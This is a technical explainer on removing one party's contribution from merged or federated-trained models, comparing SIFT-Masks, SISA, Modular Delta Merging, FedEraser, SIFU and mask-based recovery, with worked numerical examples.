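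5. To run the model for one party, apply its mask to the total and divide by the number of parties.

In the three-weight network, let the random signs be (+, −, +). Suppose Ana's training produces the changes (0.6, −0.4, 0.1) and Ben's produces (0, −0.1, 0.5), where his first change is 0 because the + sign doesn't let that weight go down. Their total is (0.6, −0.5, 0.6). Ben's mask is (no, yes, yes), so his model uses the changes (0, −0.25, 0.3). If Ana leaves, subtracting her changes from the total leaves (0, −0.1, 0.5). Ben's mask stays the same because it never depended on her, and his model now uses exactly the changes from his own training.

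The random signs block many changes that training would otherwise make, but this did little harm to the individual models. On TOFU, about 57% of the entries in each task vector were nonzero. With GPT2-XL, one of several base models compared, SIFT-Masks scored 95.7 on TOFU and TALL-masks scored 50.3. The gains were smaller elsewhere, such as on the Twitter data, where SIFT-Masks reached 83.8% and TALL-masks 82.5%.

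Nearly all of the improvement comes from the masks. Without them, the merged model in one TOFU test gave the correct answers a probability of 0.09, compared with 0.94 when each author's questions went to the model with that author's mask. So the parties no longer share one model in the full sense. The tests also measured each remaining party on its own task with its own mask, which says little about whether Ben would gain from Ana's translation skills. Partners who merged to combine their skills may find that SIFT-Masks gives each of them something close to the model they started with. (That closeness also makes masks a possible means of extraction.)

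In the largest test, Kuo and colleagues merged 2,500 models for classifying Reddit comments, which they trained as low-rank adapters to save space. SIFT-Masks was 82% accurate, against 59% for plain merging and 74% for one model trained on all the data. Keeping the adapters separate raised accuracy to 86%, but storing them took 95 GB instead of 3 GB.

### Retraining the leaver's model

Because SIFT-Masks discards the individual models, removing Ana's contribution requires retraining her model, and the new task vector must match the old one. If retraining produces τ′_Ana instead of τ_Ana, subtracting it leaves the difference, τ_Ana − τ′_Ana, in the merged model. This difference can be large. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the starting weights produces a vastly different final model.

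Kuo and colleagues therefore fix the random seeds, use deterministic GPU operations and require the same software and hardware both times. There is good evidence that this can work. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates while further training a language model with 2.8 billion weights. Rerunning the training from these records on the same type of GPU reproduced every weight. The records took up about 4 MB, compared with 11 GB for the starting model's file. The rerun took 3,192 seconds and the original 3,183, so the method saves storage but not computing time.

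A different type of GPU would usually give different weights. Donaghy and colleagues solved this problem for a model with 1.6 billion weights by fixing the order of every sum and the handling of every random number. Anyone can replay any single step of its training on several kinds of ordinary hardware and get identical results. Ana and Ben would have to adopt such a system before training, because it cannot recover details that nobody recorded.

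Retraining also requires Ana's data. Kuo and colleagues say that their method cannot remove a party whose data is no longer available. If she is leaving because her clients want their files deleted, someone must keep the files until the subtraction is finished. Saving her task vector removes the need to keep the files, though the vector is itself derived from them.

Abdullah X's records also allow exact removal after pooled training, by rerunning the training with the unwanted examples replaced by blanks that don't affect the loss. This usually takes a lot of compute, because the rerun has to start before the first unwanted example. With 20 of them scattered at random, it would cover an expected 95% of the training. Here too, the result depends on what counts as "the same procedure". Leaving the blanks in place and closing up the gaps both train the model on exactly the remaining examples,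 yet they produced different weights in all four tests that compared them.

### What removal costs

Kuo and colleagues compare the methods by how much storage they need and by how many parties' models must be retrained, in the worst case, to remove one party. In this table, T is the number of remaining parties, and storage is in multiples of one model's size. S is the number of shards into which SISA, an older approach, splits the training data.

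| Method | Parties to retrain | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on pooled data | T | 1 |
| SISA | T/S | S |
| Plain merging | 1 | 1 |
| TIES | T | 1 |
| TALL-masks | T | 1 + T/32 |
| SIFT-Masks | 1 | 1 + T/32 |

The 32 appears because a mask needs one bit per weight, while the weight takes 32 bits. With about 500 parties and 20 shards, SISA would retrain 25 parties and store 20 models. SIFT-Masks would retrain one party and store the equivalent of about 17 models, so compared with SISA it mainly saves computation. The high computing requirement for TIES assumes that nobody kept the individual vectors or the four totals.

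The paper's figure of up to 250 times less computing comes from removing 500 parties one after another. With pooled data, each departure means retraining on everyone left, first 499 parties, then 498, and so on. That adds up to about 125,000 single-party trainings, while merging requires only 499. This count assumes that each remaining party adds its own share of training every time. Measured in training steps, the gap for a single removal is smaller, because the pooled model took at most 800 steps and one party's model takes 20. Merging also takes more training at the start, with 10,000 steps for 500 parties.

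For three partners, the best choice is one that the table omits. They can store all three task vectors and retrain nothing.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. SISA divides the data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between them. The models then vote on each answer. Deleting an example affects only the model for its shard. Within a shard, training adds the data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the weights, called a snapshot, before each new slice. Retraining can then resume from the last snapshot that the deleted example had not influenced.

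With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from a dataset of house-number photographs 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster, and top-five accuracy (how often the correct answer was among the model's top five guesses) fell by 19.45 points because each model had seen too little data. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the drop to about 2 points.

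If each shard held one principal's data, removing Ana would mean deleting her model, with no retraining. But SISA keeps the models separate and combines only their answers, so this is closer to never having merged them. *FlexOlmo* (2025) applies a similar idea within one large language model. Each data owner starts from a shared public model and trains a module on its own data. The finished system has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion at a time. In a smaller test with four modules, it averaged 47.8 across eight groups of benchmarks. A comparable model trained on all the data together, using twice as much computation, averaged 51.5.

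*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that SISA's guarantee depends on people deciding what to delete without reacting to the published model. If they withdraw because they dislike the results, the random split that remains is no longer typical, and the final models have a slightly different distribution from freshly retrained ones. A business partnership could easily break this condition, since Ana might well leave because the shared model serves Ben better. In a merge of finished task vectors with fixed coefficients, her reason for leaving makes no difference, because nothing in the merge is random.

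### Modular Delta Merging

Khan, Asif and colleagues (2025), in *MDM-OC*, present Modular Delta Merging as a way for models to join a merge and leave it again without affecting the others. When a new party joins, the method removes from its task vector any part that points along the vectors already in the merge. If Ana joined first, Ben's vector becomes

τ_Ben⊥ = τ_Ben − (τ_Ben · τ_Ana / ‖τ_Ana‖²) τ_Ana,

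which is perpendicular, or orthogonal, to hers. The merged model is the base plus the trimmed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient. To remove a party, the method subtracts that party's trimmed vector times its coefficient.

Subtraction removes exactly the vector that the method added, but the result is not necessarily the model that the others would have had without that contribution. Suppose a network has two weights and both coefficients are 1. Ana's task vector is (2, 0) and Ben's is (1, 1). The part of Ben's vector that points along Ana's is (1, 0), so the method trims his to (0, 1) and the merged change is (2, 1).

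| Who leaves | Result of subtraction | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, who joined second | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Ana, who joined first | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Removing the most recently added vector works because no other vector was trimmed to accommodate it. Removing Ana's vector doesn't restore the (1, 0) component that was trimmed from Ben's vector to accommodate hers, even though he had learned that component from his own files. The trimming also leaves a trace of Ana's vector. If Ben still has his original vector, he can subtract his trimmed vector, (0, 1), from it and get (1, 0), which is the direction of Ana's entire task vector.

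With two parties, the length of the missing piece is the length of Ben's vector times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is zero if the vectors were perpendicular before trimming, as they nearly were in some of the reinforcement-trained pairs. It is largest when the parties' training changed the weights in similar ways. In the example, Ben's vector loses a piece 71% as long as the original. Repeating the trimming without Ana's vector restores the piece, but this requires keeping everyone's untrimmed vectors and is no longer a simple subtraction.

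The full method departs from the conditions for exactness in other ways. It chooses all the coefficients together to minimize the loss on every party's validation data, so Ben's coefficient depends on Ana's model. For stability, it also penalizes changes to weights that matter to earlier tasks and trains on artificial examples of those tasks. Both measures could carry information about a party beyond what is in its trimmed vector.

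Orthogonality seems to improve the merge. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs divided here into 20 tasks, the full method reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 72.2% without the projection. Khan and colleagues also report that removing a model reduced accuracy by 1.8% on image tasks and 2.3% on language tasks, compared with 12.3% and 14.7% for task arithmetic.

They did not compare the result with a merge that had excluded the leaver from the start, so these figures cannot show that removal was exact. In task arithmetic with fixed coefficients, subtraction gives the retrained reference apart from rounding, so a 12.3% drop would be the true effect of the party's departure. A small drop could mean that the remaining parties kept their own skills, or that they kept some of the leaver's.

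## Subtraction after the merged model has gone on learning

Ana and Ben will probably keep training the shared model after they merge, since new client files and freight documents keep arriving. Once they do, even a complete record of everyone's updates is not enough to subtract one person's contribution exactly.

A network with a single weight shows why. The weight starts at 0. The best value is 4 for Ana's files and 2 for Ben's. Ana and Ben take turns training for two rounds, and each training step moves the weight halfway to the best value for the files of whoever is training.

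| Step | Weight before | Update | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ana | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

Subtracting Ana's updates, which total 3, from the result of 2.5 gives −0.5. But if Ben had trained alone, his two steps would have taken the weight from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5.

Subtraction fails because Ben's updates depended on Ana's. His first update was 0 because she had already moved the weight to his target, and his second was negative because she had then moved it too far. Without her, his updates would have been +1 and +0.5. His saved updates are accurate, but only as a record of what he did to a model she had changed.

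The order matters too. If Ben goes first, the weight ends at 3.125 and Ana's updates total 2.375, so subtracting them gives 0.75, while the retrained reference is still 1.5.

### Federated learning

The best-studied real case is federated learning, in which clients such as phones or hospitals train a shared model. In each round, a server sends out the current model, the clients train it on their own data and return their updates, and the server adds the average update to the model. From the second round on, every client starts from a model that already contains the others' work. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Unlearning*, call this knowledge permeation. By the time a client leaves, its information has spread to all the others.

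Here is the one-weight example again, with Ana and Ben now training side by side.

| Round | Ana's update | Ben's update | Merged weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | +1.25 | +0.25 | 2.25 |

After round 1, the subtraction formula for averages still works. Doubling 1.5 and subtracting Ana's 2 gives 1, which is what Ben would have reached alone. After round 2, the same calculation gives 4.5 − 3.25 = 1.25 instead of 1.5.

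The error grows as training continues. After ten rounds, the merged weight has settled at about 3, but Ana still pushes it up by 0.5 in every round and Ben still pushes it down by 0.5. These updates cancel in the model, but each person's recorded total keeps growing. Ana's recorded updates now total about 8, so subtraction gives about −2, while training with Ben alone would have brought the weight to almost exactly 2.

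### Subtracting the history and imitating the old model

In *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022) accept that subtraction will damage the model and then try to mend it:

1. During training, the server saves every client's updates.
2. When a client leaves, the server subtracts that client's share of every round's average from the final model.
3. The server runs the old merged model on unlabelled data and trains the damaged model to reproduce its probabilities.

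The remaining clients do nothing, and the server needs only about as much unlabelled data as one client holds. Wu and colleagues tested the method with five or ten clients on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Before removal | After subtraction | After imitation | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0 | 52.2 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
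| CIFAR-10 | 80.8 | 10.0 | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| Traffic signs | 93.0 | 3.9 | 92.1 | 92.7 |

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so 10% is what guessing would score. Subtraction had wiped out what everyone contributed.

To check that the leaver's influence was gone, the team had that client plant a backdoor, a pattern of pixels that made the model misclassify pictures containing it. The backdoor worked more than 99% of the time before removal. After removal, it never worked on two of the datasets, and on CIFAR-10 its success rate was 6.4%, close to the 7.0% that the retrained model showed through ordinary mistakes.

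A backdoor is an easy case for this method, though. The teacher in step 3 is the old model, which still has everything the leaver contributed. The student doesn't learn the backdoor because its trigger pattern never appears in the unlabelled pictures. If the unlabelled data included German text, however, the student would relearn Ana's translation skill from the old model.

The repair also makes it harder to remove the next client's contribution. The imitation step changes the weights in ways that no client's saved updates record, so if Carla leaves after Ana, those updates no longer add up to the current model.

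### Recalibrating stored updates

FedEraser, the method that Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Federated Unlearning*, rebuilds the model from its starting point instead of subtracting from the final one. During training, the server stores the clients' updates at regular intervals, such as every second round. When Ana leaves, it discards hers and proceeds as follows:

1. Apply the others' first stored updates to the original starting model. They need no correction, because Ana had not yet influenced that model.
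2. For the next stored round, have the remaining clients train briefly from the rebuilt model.
3. Give each client's stored update the direction of this new update but keep its old length.
4. Average the corrected updates, add the result to the model, and go on to the next stored round.

If U is a stored update and Û the new one, the corrected update is

‖U‖ · Û/‖Û‖.

In the side-by-side example, with every round stored, FedEraser's rule gives 1.25 after two rounds, no better than subtraction, because Ben's second update already pointed the right way and only its length was wrong. After ten rounds, it gives about 1.6, compared with −2 for subtraction and 2 for retraining. The remaining error comes from the old update lengths, which still reflect Ana's presence.

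Storing updates from only every second round and halving the clients' training makes FedEraser about four times faster than retraining. In Liu and colleagues' tests with 20 clients and four datasets, its accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 0.61% on average. On CIFAR-10, FedEraser scored 56.2%, while adding up the stored updates without correcting them scored 40.8%. Liu and colleagues also compared the models' weights, which few such papers do. On census data, the last layer's weights were at an average angle of about 4° to the retrained model's, compared with 10.6° without the correction.

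### Reversing the leaver's own training

Saved updates can leak information about the data behind them, so a server may not be allowed to keep any. Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning*, designed a method for this case. They had organizations such as banks and hospitals in mind, which are closer to principals than phones are. Most of the work falls to the client that leaves:

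1. Ana takes the merged model and subtracts her own latest model from it, with the usual rescaling. This gives her the average of the other clients' latest models.
2. Starting there, she trains in reverse on her own files, so that each step raises the loss instead of lowering it.
3. She keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the starting point. The loss has no upper limit, and without this restriction she would end up with something like a random model.
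4. The other clients train the result for a few rounds to restore its performance.

In a backdoor test on MNIST with five clients, the model was 95.3% accurate on normal images after one round of step 4. Retraining took more than five rounds to reach that accuracy. Across the datasets, the method cut communication by a factor of up to 24.

Ana must still have her files and must cooperate. Ben must also trust her, since a resentful partner could return a damaged model. *FedQUIT* (2024) likewise has the departing participant remove its contribution on its own device. It uses imitation, takes a single round, and needs no stored updates or public data.

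The starting point in step 1 still carries some of Ana's influence. After two rounds of the side-by-side example, it is Ben's latest model, which is at 1.75 but would have been at 1.5 without her. Reversal can also go too far, because a model that never saw Ana's files may still handle them well. Halimi and colleagues encountered this when the leaving client's pictures were mirror images. On CIFAR-10, a model retrained without that client still classified 71.14% of mirrored pictures correctly, about as many as normal ones. They left CIFAR-10 out of that test because there was nothing distinctive to remove.

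### Going back and adding noise

*SIFU*, by Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2024), is the only one of these four repairs with a formal guarantee. It returns to an earlier version of the model that the leaver had influenced less, then adds random noise to hide the remaining influence.

During training, the server measures how much each round's average would change if it left out a given client. Call this change Δ_s for round s. It then computes an upper limit on the distance between the model after n rounds and the one that would exist without that client:

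Ψ(n) = Σ_s B^{(n−s−1)K} Δ_s, with s running from 0 to n − 1.

K is the number of training steps a client takes in each round, and B is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the gap between two models. In the side-by-side example, every step halves the gap, so B = ½. Leaving Ana out changes the result of each round by 0.5. The limit on the gap after two rounds is therefore ½ × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, which equals the distance between 2.25 and 1.5.

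When a client leaves, the server finds the latest model for which Ψ is below a chosen threshold, adds Gaussian noise to every weight, and has the remaining clients train from there. The standard deviation of the noise is

σ = (Ψ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)),

where ε and δ set the tolerance, as in the definition of removal that compares probabilities. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, σ is about 6.2 times Ψ. For the weight of 2.25, that means noise with a standard deviation of 4.7, enough to drown it. Going back further reduces the noise but requires more retraining. At the starting model no noise is needed, and the method becomes ordinary retraining.

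The server needs to store only one earlier model per client, and the guarantee also covers clients who leave one after another. But for neural networks B is greater than 1, so the limit grows very quickly. If B were 1.01, a thousand steps would multiply an early difference by about 21,000. In their neural-network tests, Fraboni and colleagues set B = 1, the value their theorem gives for convex (bowl-shaped) losses. They justify this choice by experiment, so the proof does not cover those models.

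The four repairs compare as follows.

| Repair | Records and data needed | Who does the work | Closeness to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract and imitate | Update histories, unlabelled data | The server | Accuracy within 1 point |
| FedEraser | Stored updates, remaining clients' data | Remaining clients, for about a quarter of the retraining time | Accuracy within about 1 point |
| Reversal | Leaver's data and latest model, remaining clients' data | The leaver, then the others for a few rounds | Similar accuracy |
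| SIFU | One earlier model per client, remaining clients' data | Remaining clients, from the earlier model on | Formal tolerance, if B is set correctly |

The closeness figures for the first three come from their inventors' own tests. Similar accuracy also doesn't rule out that the model still contains hidden knowledge from the leaver.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The early methods have done less well in later comparisons. Fraboni and colleagues found that FedEraser could need more rounds than retraining to reach a required accuracy. Nguyen and Pham (2026) later tested eight methods with 64 clients in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*. On CIFAR-10, with the data spread fairly evenly, the retrained model scored 86.93% on the remaining clients' data and FedEraser scored 24.67%.

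Nguyen and Pham's own method did best, at 84.08%. During training, the server keeps a summary of the direction of each client's updates to the last layer. When a client leaves, the server picks 25 of the remaining clients to do the retraining, favouring those whose updates agreed with the merged model's progress and differed from the departing client's. Counting the original training as well, this cuts communication by about 69% and computation by 57–61%. The method would be of little use to Ana and Ben, who have no large pool of clients to choose from.

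The leaving client in these tests had wrongly labelled data, and the ranking treats lower accuracy on that data as better. On unevenly spread CIFAR-10 data, one version of the new method scored 0% on the wrongly labelled data, and the retrained model scored 6.93%. The 0% score is too low if the goal is to match retraining, which *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, a 2026 survey, still calls the gold standard.

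Part of the difficulty comes from the order in which a model learned its data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied methods that use only the data to be removed, such as reversing the training on it. They proved for a class of linear models that if two models learn the same datasets in different orders, this reversal makes their predictions diverge exponentially. At most one of them can then match a model retrained without that data.

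The one-weight example behaves the same way. When Ana and Ben took turns, the weight ended at 2.5 if Ana went first and 3.125 if Ben did. Suppose each reversed step moves the weight away from Ana's target of 4 by half its current distance from that target. Two such steps take 2.5 down to about 0.6, and 3.125 down to about 2.0. The correct answer in both cases is 1.5, so the two steps overshoot if Ana went first and fall short if Ben did.

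Yu and colleagues found the effect in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained each on the same four datasets, changing only when the safety data came, and then tried to remove that data. Removal reduced accuracy on GSM8K maths problems by an amount that varied by over 20% between orders. It was usually slowest when the safety data had come last. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, reversed training lowered the log-probability of the unwanted answers by 2.9 when the safety data had come last and by 7.2 to 14.9 in the other orders. So Ana's latest files might be the hardest to remove. The result does not apply to methods that use the remaining parties' data or plan for removal during training.

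Some recent work applies federated unlearning to the adapters of large language models. In *Dual-Phase Federated Deep Unlearning via Weight-Aware Rollback and Reconstruction* (2025), the server first removes the departing participant's largest contributions from the shared adapter. It then trains a second network on the adapter before and after this change, and uses that network to produce the final adapter. The problem is harder without a server. *Priority-Aware Learning-Unlearning Correction for Dynamic Decentralized LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers devices that hold only their current adapters, and identifies an open question: how to correct these adapters in a limited number of rounds after a member leaves. *FIRM* (2026) aims to remove chosen knowledge rather than one party's whole contribution.

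### Merging language models again and again

Developers have reason to merge repeatedly, because it often works better than merging once. In *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough*, Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared merging once at the end of training with what they call many-shot merging, keeping the total amount of training the same. In many-shot merging, each specialist trains for a while, the team merges the specialists, and each then continues training from the merged model, for five rounds in all.

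Repeated merging did better in 15 of the 16 combinations of four merging methods and four base models with 2 to 8 billion weights, the exception being TIES on Qwen-3-4B. With task arithmetic on Llama-3.2-3B, the average normalized score rose from 0.706 to 0.857. The specialist models were for tasks such as maths and safety, not for different principals.

Each task vector in this procedure is still calculated the usual way, as the specialist's weights minus the original base, but from the second round on it also contains the other specialists' work. The one-weight example shows the consequence, with two training steps each and plain averaging.

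| Procedure | Ana's task vector | Ben's task vector | Merged weight | After subtracting Ana's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge once, at the end | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Merge after every step | 2.75 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1.75 |

The two merged models are identical, but subtraction gives the correct 1.5 only in the first case. In the second, Ben's vector includes 0.25 that he would not have had without Ana. Nobody could tell from the merged weight alone which case applied, so the partners would need both the vectors and a record of how they trained.

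Im and colleagues' own method, METIS, ties the parties together even more closely. In each round, it gives more weight to the specialists whose tasks the last merged model handled poorly:

α_i = exp(G_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(G_j/λ).

Here, G_i is the loss of the last merged model on task i minus the loss of the newly trained specialist, and λ controls how strongly the weights respond. Every party's coefficient therefore depends on every other party's model. METIS also drops changes that too few specialists support, so whether one of Ben's changes is kept can depend on whether Ana's model is included. METIS had the highest average score on all four base models.

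Ana and Ben can keep their merged model up to date without giving up exact subtraction. Each keeps training a separate copy that has never received the other's updates, and from time to time they merge the two copies again, starting from the original base. But they lose whatever they might have gained by learning from each other's progress.

### Models made by imitation

A student model trained purely by imitation never contained Ana's task vector, so there is no vector of hers to subtract. Wu and colleagues note, in explaining the technique's origins, that the student can be smaller than its teachers. In that case, Ana's task vector would have more entries than the student has weights and couldn't be subtracted from them.

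Saving the student's updates doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the student gives a next word a probability of 0.6, while Ana's model gives it 0.9 and Ben's gives it 0.5. If the student learns from the average of its teachers, its target is 0.7, and training pushes it up in proportion to the difference of 0.1. This difference can be split into +0.15 from Ana and −0.05 from Ben, but both figures depend on the student's current 0.6, which is itself the result of earlier training on both teachers. If Ana had never taken part, the student might have been at 0.4, and Ben's model would have pushed it up instead of down.

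When a student starts from merged weights, as in Liang and colleagues' recipe, it contains Ana's task vector from the beginning. Subtracting her share at the end would still leave the later changes, which training fitted to a model containing it. To remove her contribution exactly, Ben would have to go back to a starting model without her weights and repeat the imitation without her model as a teacher.

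## Separating a merged model without records of its parts

Suppose Ana and Ben have both lost their original models and have only the merged one. Task arithmetic with λ = 1 raised one weight by 7 from its base value. That could be Ana's 4 plus Ben's 3, or Ana's 10 plus Ben's −3, and there is no way to tell which from the sum alone.

The same is true at every weight. If they still have the base model, which is usually a public download, they can calculate the total change. This gives one equation per weight:

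τ_Ana + τ_Ben = θ_merged − θ_base.

A model with a billion weights gives a billion equations for two billion unknowns. Any list of a billion numbers could be Ana's task vector, because some vector for Ben would make up the rest of the total. A third partner would add another billion unknowns and no equations, and so would losing the base model. More computing power doesn't help. If Ana had recorded a hash of her file, she could recognize the right answer, but she would have far too many candidates to try.

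Most of the candidates are absurd, of course. Adding a random list of numbers to the base model would not produce a good translator. Anyone who knows something more about the parts can therefore narrow the choice, sometimes to a single answer. If Ben finds his old file, for example, subtracting his task vector from the total gives Ana's. (Ana could also use her client files to estimate her contribution, which is a different approach.)

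### Extra knowledge that makes the parts recoverable

Knowing which weights each party changed may be enough to separate their contributions. If Ana trained only the first half of the weights and Ben only the second half, each can read off their own changes. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, trained eight image classifiers, letting each change only its own random eighth of the weights. The merge preserved every change, apart from a common scaling factor. Even so, the merged model's average accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 89.8% for the separate classifiers, and an ordinary merge lost about the same proportion. So a merged model can be bad at Ana's task and still contain all her changes, and anyone who knows which weights she trained can recover them.

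Ordinary fine-tuning changes most of the weights, but only a few of the changes may matter. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, searched fine-tuned models for the smallest set of changes that preserved their skills. On twelve language tasks, keeping only the changes to 1% of the weights recovered 99% of the fine-tuned performance. For most pairs of tasks, the two sets shared less than 5% of their combined weights. The sets for four sentiment-judging tasks overlapped more, and their changes to the shared weights were nearly parallel. A translation agency's contribution might therefore be easier to separate from a freight company's than from another translation agency's. But finding these sets required each fine-tuned model and, for the best results, a few examples of its task.

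Another useful fact would be that both parties trained low-rank adapters. In a matrix with 16.8 million entries, two unknown rank-16 changes have only about 262,000 unknowns between them. There are now far more equations than unknowns, but surprisingly this is still not enough. The simplest case is a two-by-two matrix that is the sum of two matrices of rank 1, meaning that within each one, the rows are multiples of each other. With a semicolon marking the start of a new row, two possible splits are

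[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

[1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½].

All four matrices on the right have rank 1, so either pair could be Ana's and Ben's adapters. In general, two adapters of rank r leave 2r² numbers undetermined in each matrix. For rank 16 that is 512 numbers, far fewer than 16.8 million, but the split is still not unique.

The uncertainty disappears if the directions each party's changes can take are known and are linearly independent of the other parties' directions. In a network with two weights, let the total change be (3, 1). If Ana's vector is a multiple of (1, 0) and Ben's is a multiple of (1, 1), only Ben can have changed the second weight. His vector must be (1, 1), which leaves (2, 0) for Ana. Knowing only that the two vectors are perpendicular, as task vectors often nearly are, would not be enough, because different perpendicular pairs can have the same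 sum. For example, (3, 0) + (0, 1) and (1, 2) + (2, −1) both equal (3, 1).

Finally, the partners may have several merges with different members, which they can compare to isolate Ana's part. With task arithmetic and a fixed λ of 1, subtracting the merge of Ben and Carla from the merge of Ana, Ben and Carla gives exactly Ana's task vector. With plain averaging, the partners first multiply each average change by its number of members. They can also recover Ana's part without two merges that differ only by her. Suppose that at one weight the summed change is 3 for Ana and Ben, 7 for Ana and Carla, and 2 for Ben and Carla. Ana's part is then (3 + 7 − 2)/2 = 4.

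Removing Ana's contribution can expose it. If Ben and Carla replace the merged model with the exact retrained reference after she leaves, any customer who downloaded both versions can subtract one from the other to obtain her task vector. The customer's copy of her model becomes more accurate as the removal improves.

### Merges with unknown members

Someone might have many merges without knowing who took part in each. This can happen in federated learning with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Disaggregation*, write the server's problem as

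G = P·U.

Each row of G is the sum from one round, each row of U is one client's update, and P is a table of ones and zeros recording which clients took part in each round. A server with P could solve for U, given enough rounds with different participants. The sums alone are not enough, because many columns of ones and zeros are consistent with them, nothing links a column to a particular client, and the search takes exponential time.

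Lam and colleagues' attack also uses statistics that servers collect to monitor devices. These might show that a phone took part three times in the first five rounds and twice in the next five. With such counts, the attack reconstructed P exactly in simulations with up to thousands of clients, then used it to recover the individual updates.

The attack also requires the server to hold the shared model fixed, so that each client keeps sending nearly the same update. If the updates vary slightly, the attack recovers each client's average update. In normal training, the model changes after every round, and the updates change with it.

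### TALL-masks and EMR-Merging

In an ordinary merge of two fully fine-tuned models, the partners may have none of this knowledge. Several methods avoid the problem by computing a small amount of data from the original models before anyone discards them. One is Wang and colleagues' TALL-masks, the method with interdependent masks that SIFT-Masks improves on. For each party, it computes a mask meant to bring the merged change as close as possible to that party's task vector.

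Keeping the merged change at a weight leaves an error of |τ_total − τ_t|, the size of everyone else's combined change. Replacing it with zero leaves an error of |τ_t|, the size of the party's own change. The best mask therefore keeps the merged change wherever |τ_t| ≥ |τ_total − τ_t|, which is the TALL-masks rule with its threshold λ_t set to 1. This example uses that threshold, but in practice Wang and colleagues use thresholds between 0.2 and 0.6, which keep more weights, and choose the one that gives each task the best validation accuracy.

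| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's task vector | 4 | 0.1 | −3 |
| Ben's task vector | 0.2 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 4.2 | 5.1 | −2.9 |
| Ana's mask | yes | no | yes |
| Sum after applying Ana's mask | 4.2 | 0 | −2.9 |

The result is close to Ana's task vector, but it still includes Ben's 0.2 and 0.1 and lacks her 0.1. The method works well here because at every weight one party's change is much larger than the other's. If Ana's change were 4 and Ben's −3.9, the sum would be 0.1, and neither keeping it nor replacing it with zero would give anything near 4.

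Such cancellations seem to do little harm in practice. The next table gives the average percent accuracy of models merged by task arithmetic. The image tasks used CLIP ViT-B/32, a small image model, and the language tasks used T5-large.

| Tasks | Original models | Merged model | Merged model with masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 image tasks | 92.8 | 70.8 | 92.6 |
| 20 image tasks | 91.3 | 60.6 | 90.6 |
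| 7 language tasks | 85.9 | 71.9 | 86.8 |
| 11 language tasks | 78.7 | 63.6 | 76.5 |

The masks recovered about 99% of the original models' single-task performance on images and between 95% and 102% on language, including merges made with TIES. Each party's mask takes one bit per weight. For the 20 image tasks, the base model, the merged vector and all the masks took up 8.2 gigabits, compared with 57 for the separate models.

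Wang and colleagues' conclusion that merging preserves the information each task needs is only partly right, because they calculated every mask from an original task vector. A mask for a model with a billion weights has a billion entries, each recording whether Ana's change to that weight was large compared with everyone else's. Nobody could work out those entries from the merged weights alone. Performance also depends heavily on which weights the mask marks. When the team instead marked the 10% of weights that each party had changed most, the masks recovered 82.1% of performance on the 20 image tasks, compared with 99.2% for the original masks.

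For Ana, a mask is therefore a kind of backup, which she has to make while she still has her original model. It is one thirty-second the size of that model and is useless without the merged model.

*EMR-Merging* (2024) uses a similar aid. It combines the signs and sizes of all the task vectors into one unified vector, then calculates a mask and a scaling factor for each party. The party's model is

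θ_base + λ_t · (M_t ⊙ τ_unified),

where M_t is the mask, λ_t is the scaling factor and ⊙ means multiplying weight by weight. The mask corrects the direction of the change and the scaling factor corrects its size. Making them requires no data or further training, but it does require the original task vectors. *Training-free Task Classification for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2026) describes both methods alongside TSV-C, which compresses the task vectors directly by exploiting their low rank. Masks are arguably another form of compression, one that uses the merged vector to fill in the missing detail.

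### ReTeX

A more recent method, ReTeX, appears to need even less. In *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) report recovering over 95% of the individual models' performance from a single stored set of merged weights. On eight image tasks, the original models scored 92.9% on average, and a model made by simply averaging their weights scored 66.3%. ReTeX raised that score to 92.2%.

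This seems to contradict the counting argument, but the paper's own algebra shows why it does not. If a merge uses the coefficients λᵢ, rearranging its formula gives

θ_Ana = (1/λ_Ana) · [θ_merged − (1 − Σᵢ λᵢ) · θ_base − Σ_{i≠Ana} λᵢθᵢ],

where the first sum includes Ana and the second leaves her out. To recover Ana's model exactly, one has to subtract the base model and everybody else's models in the right proportions. The formula is correct but no help to someone who has lost those models.

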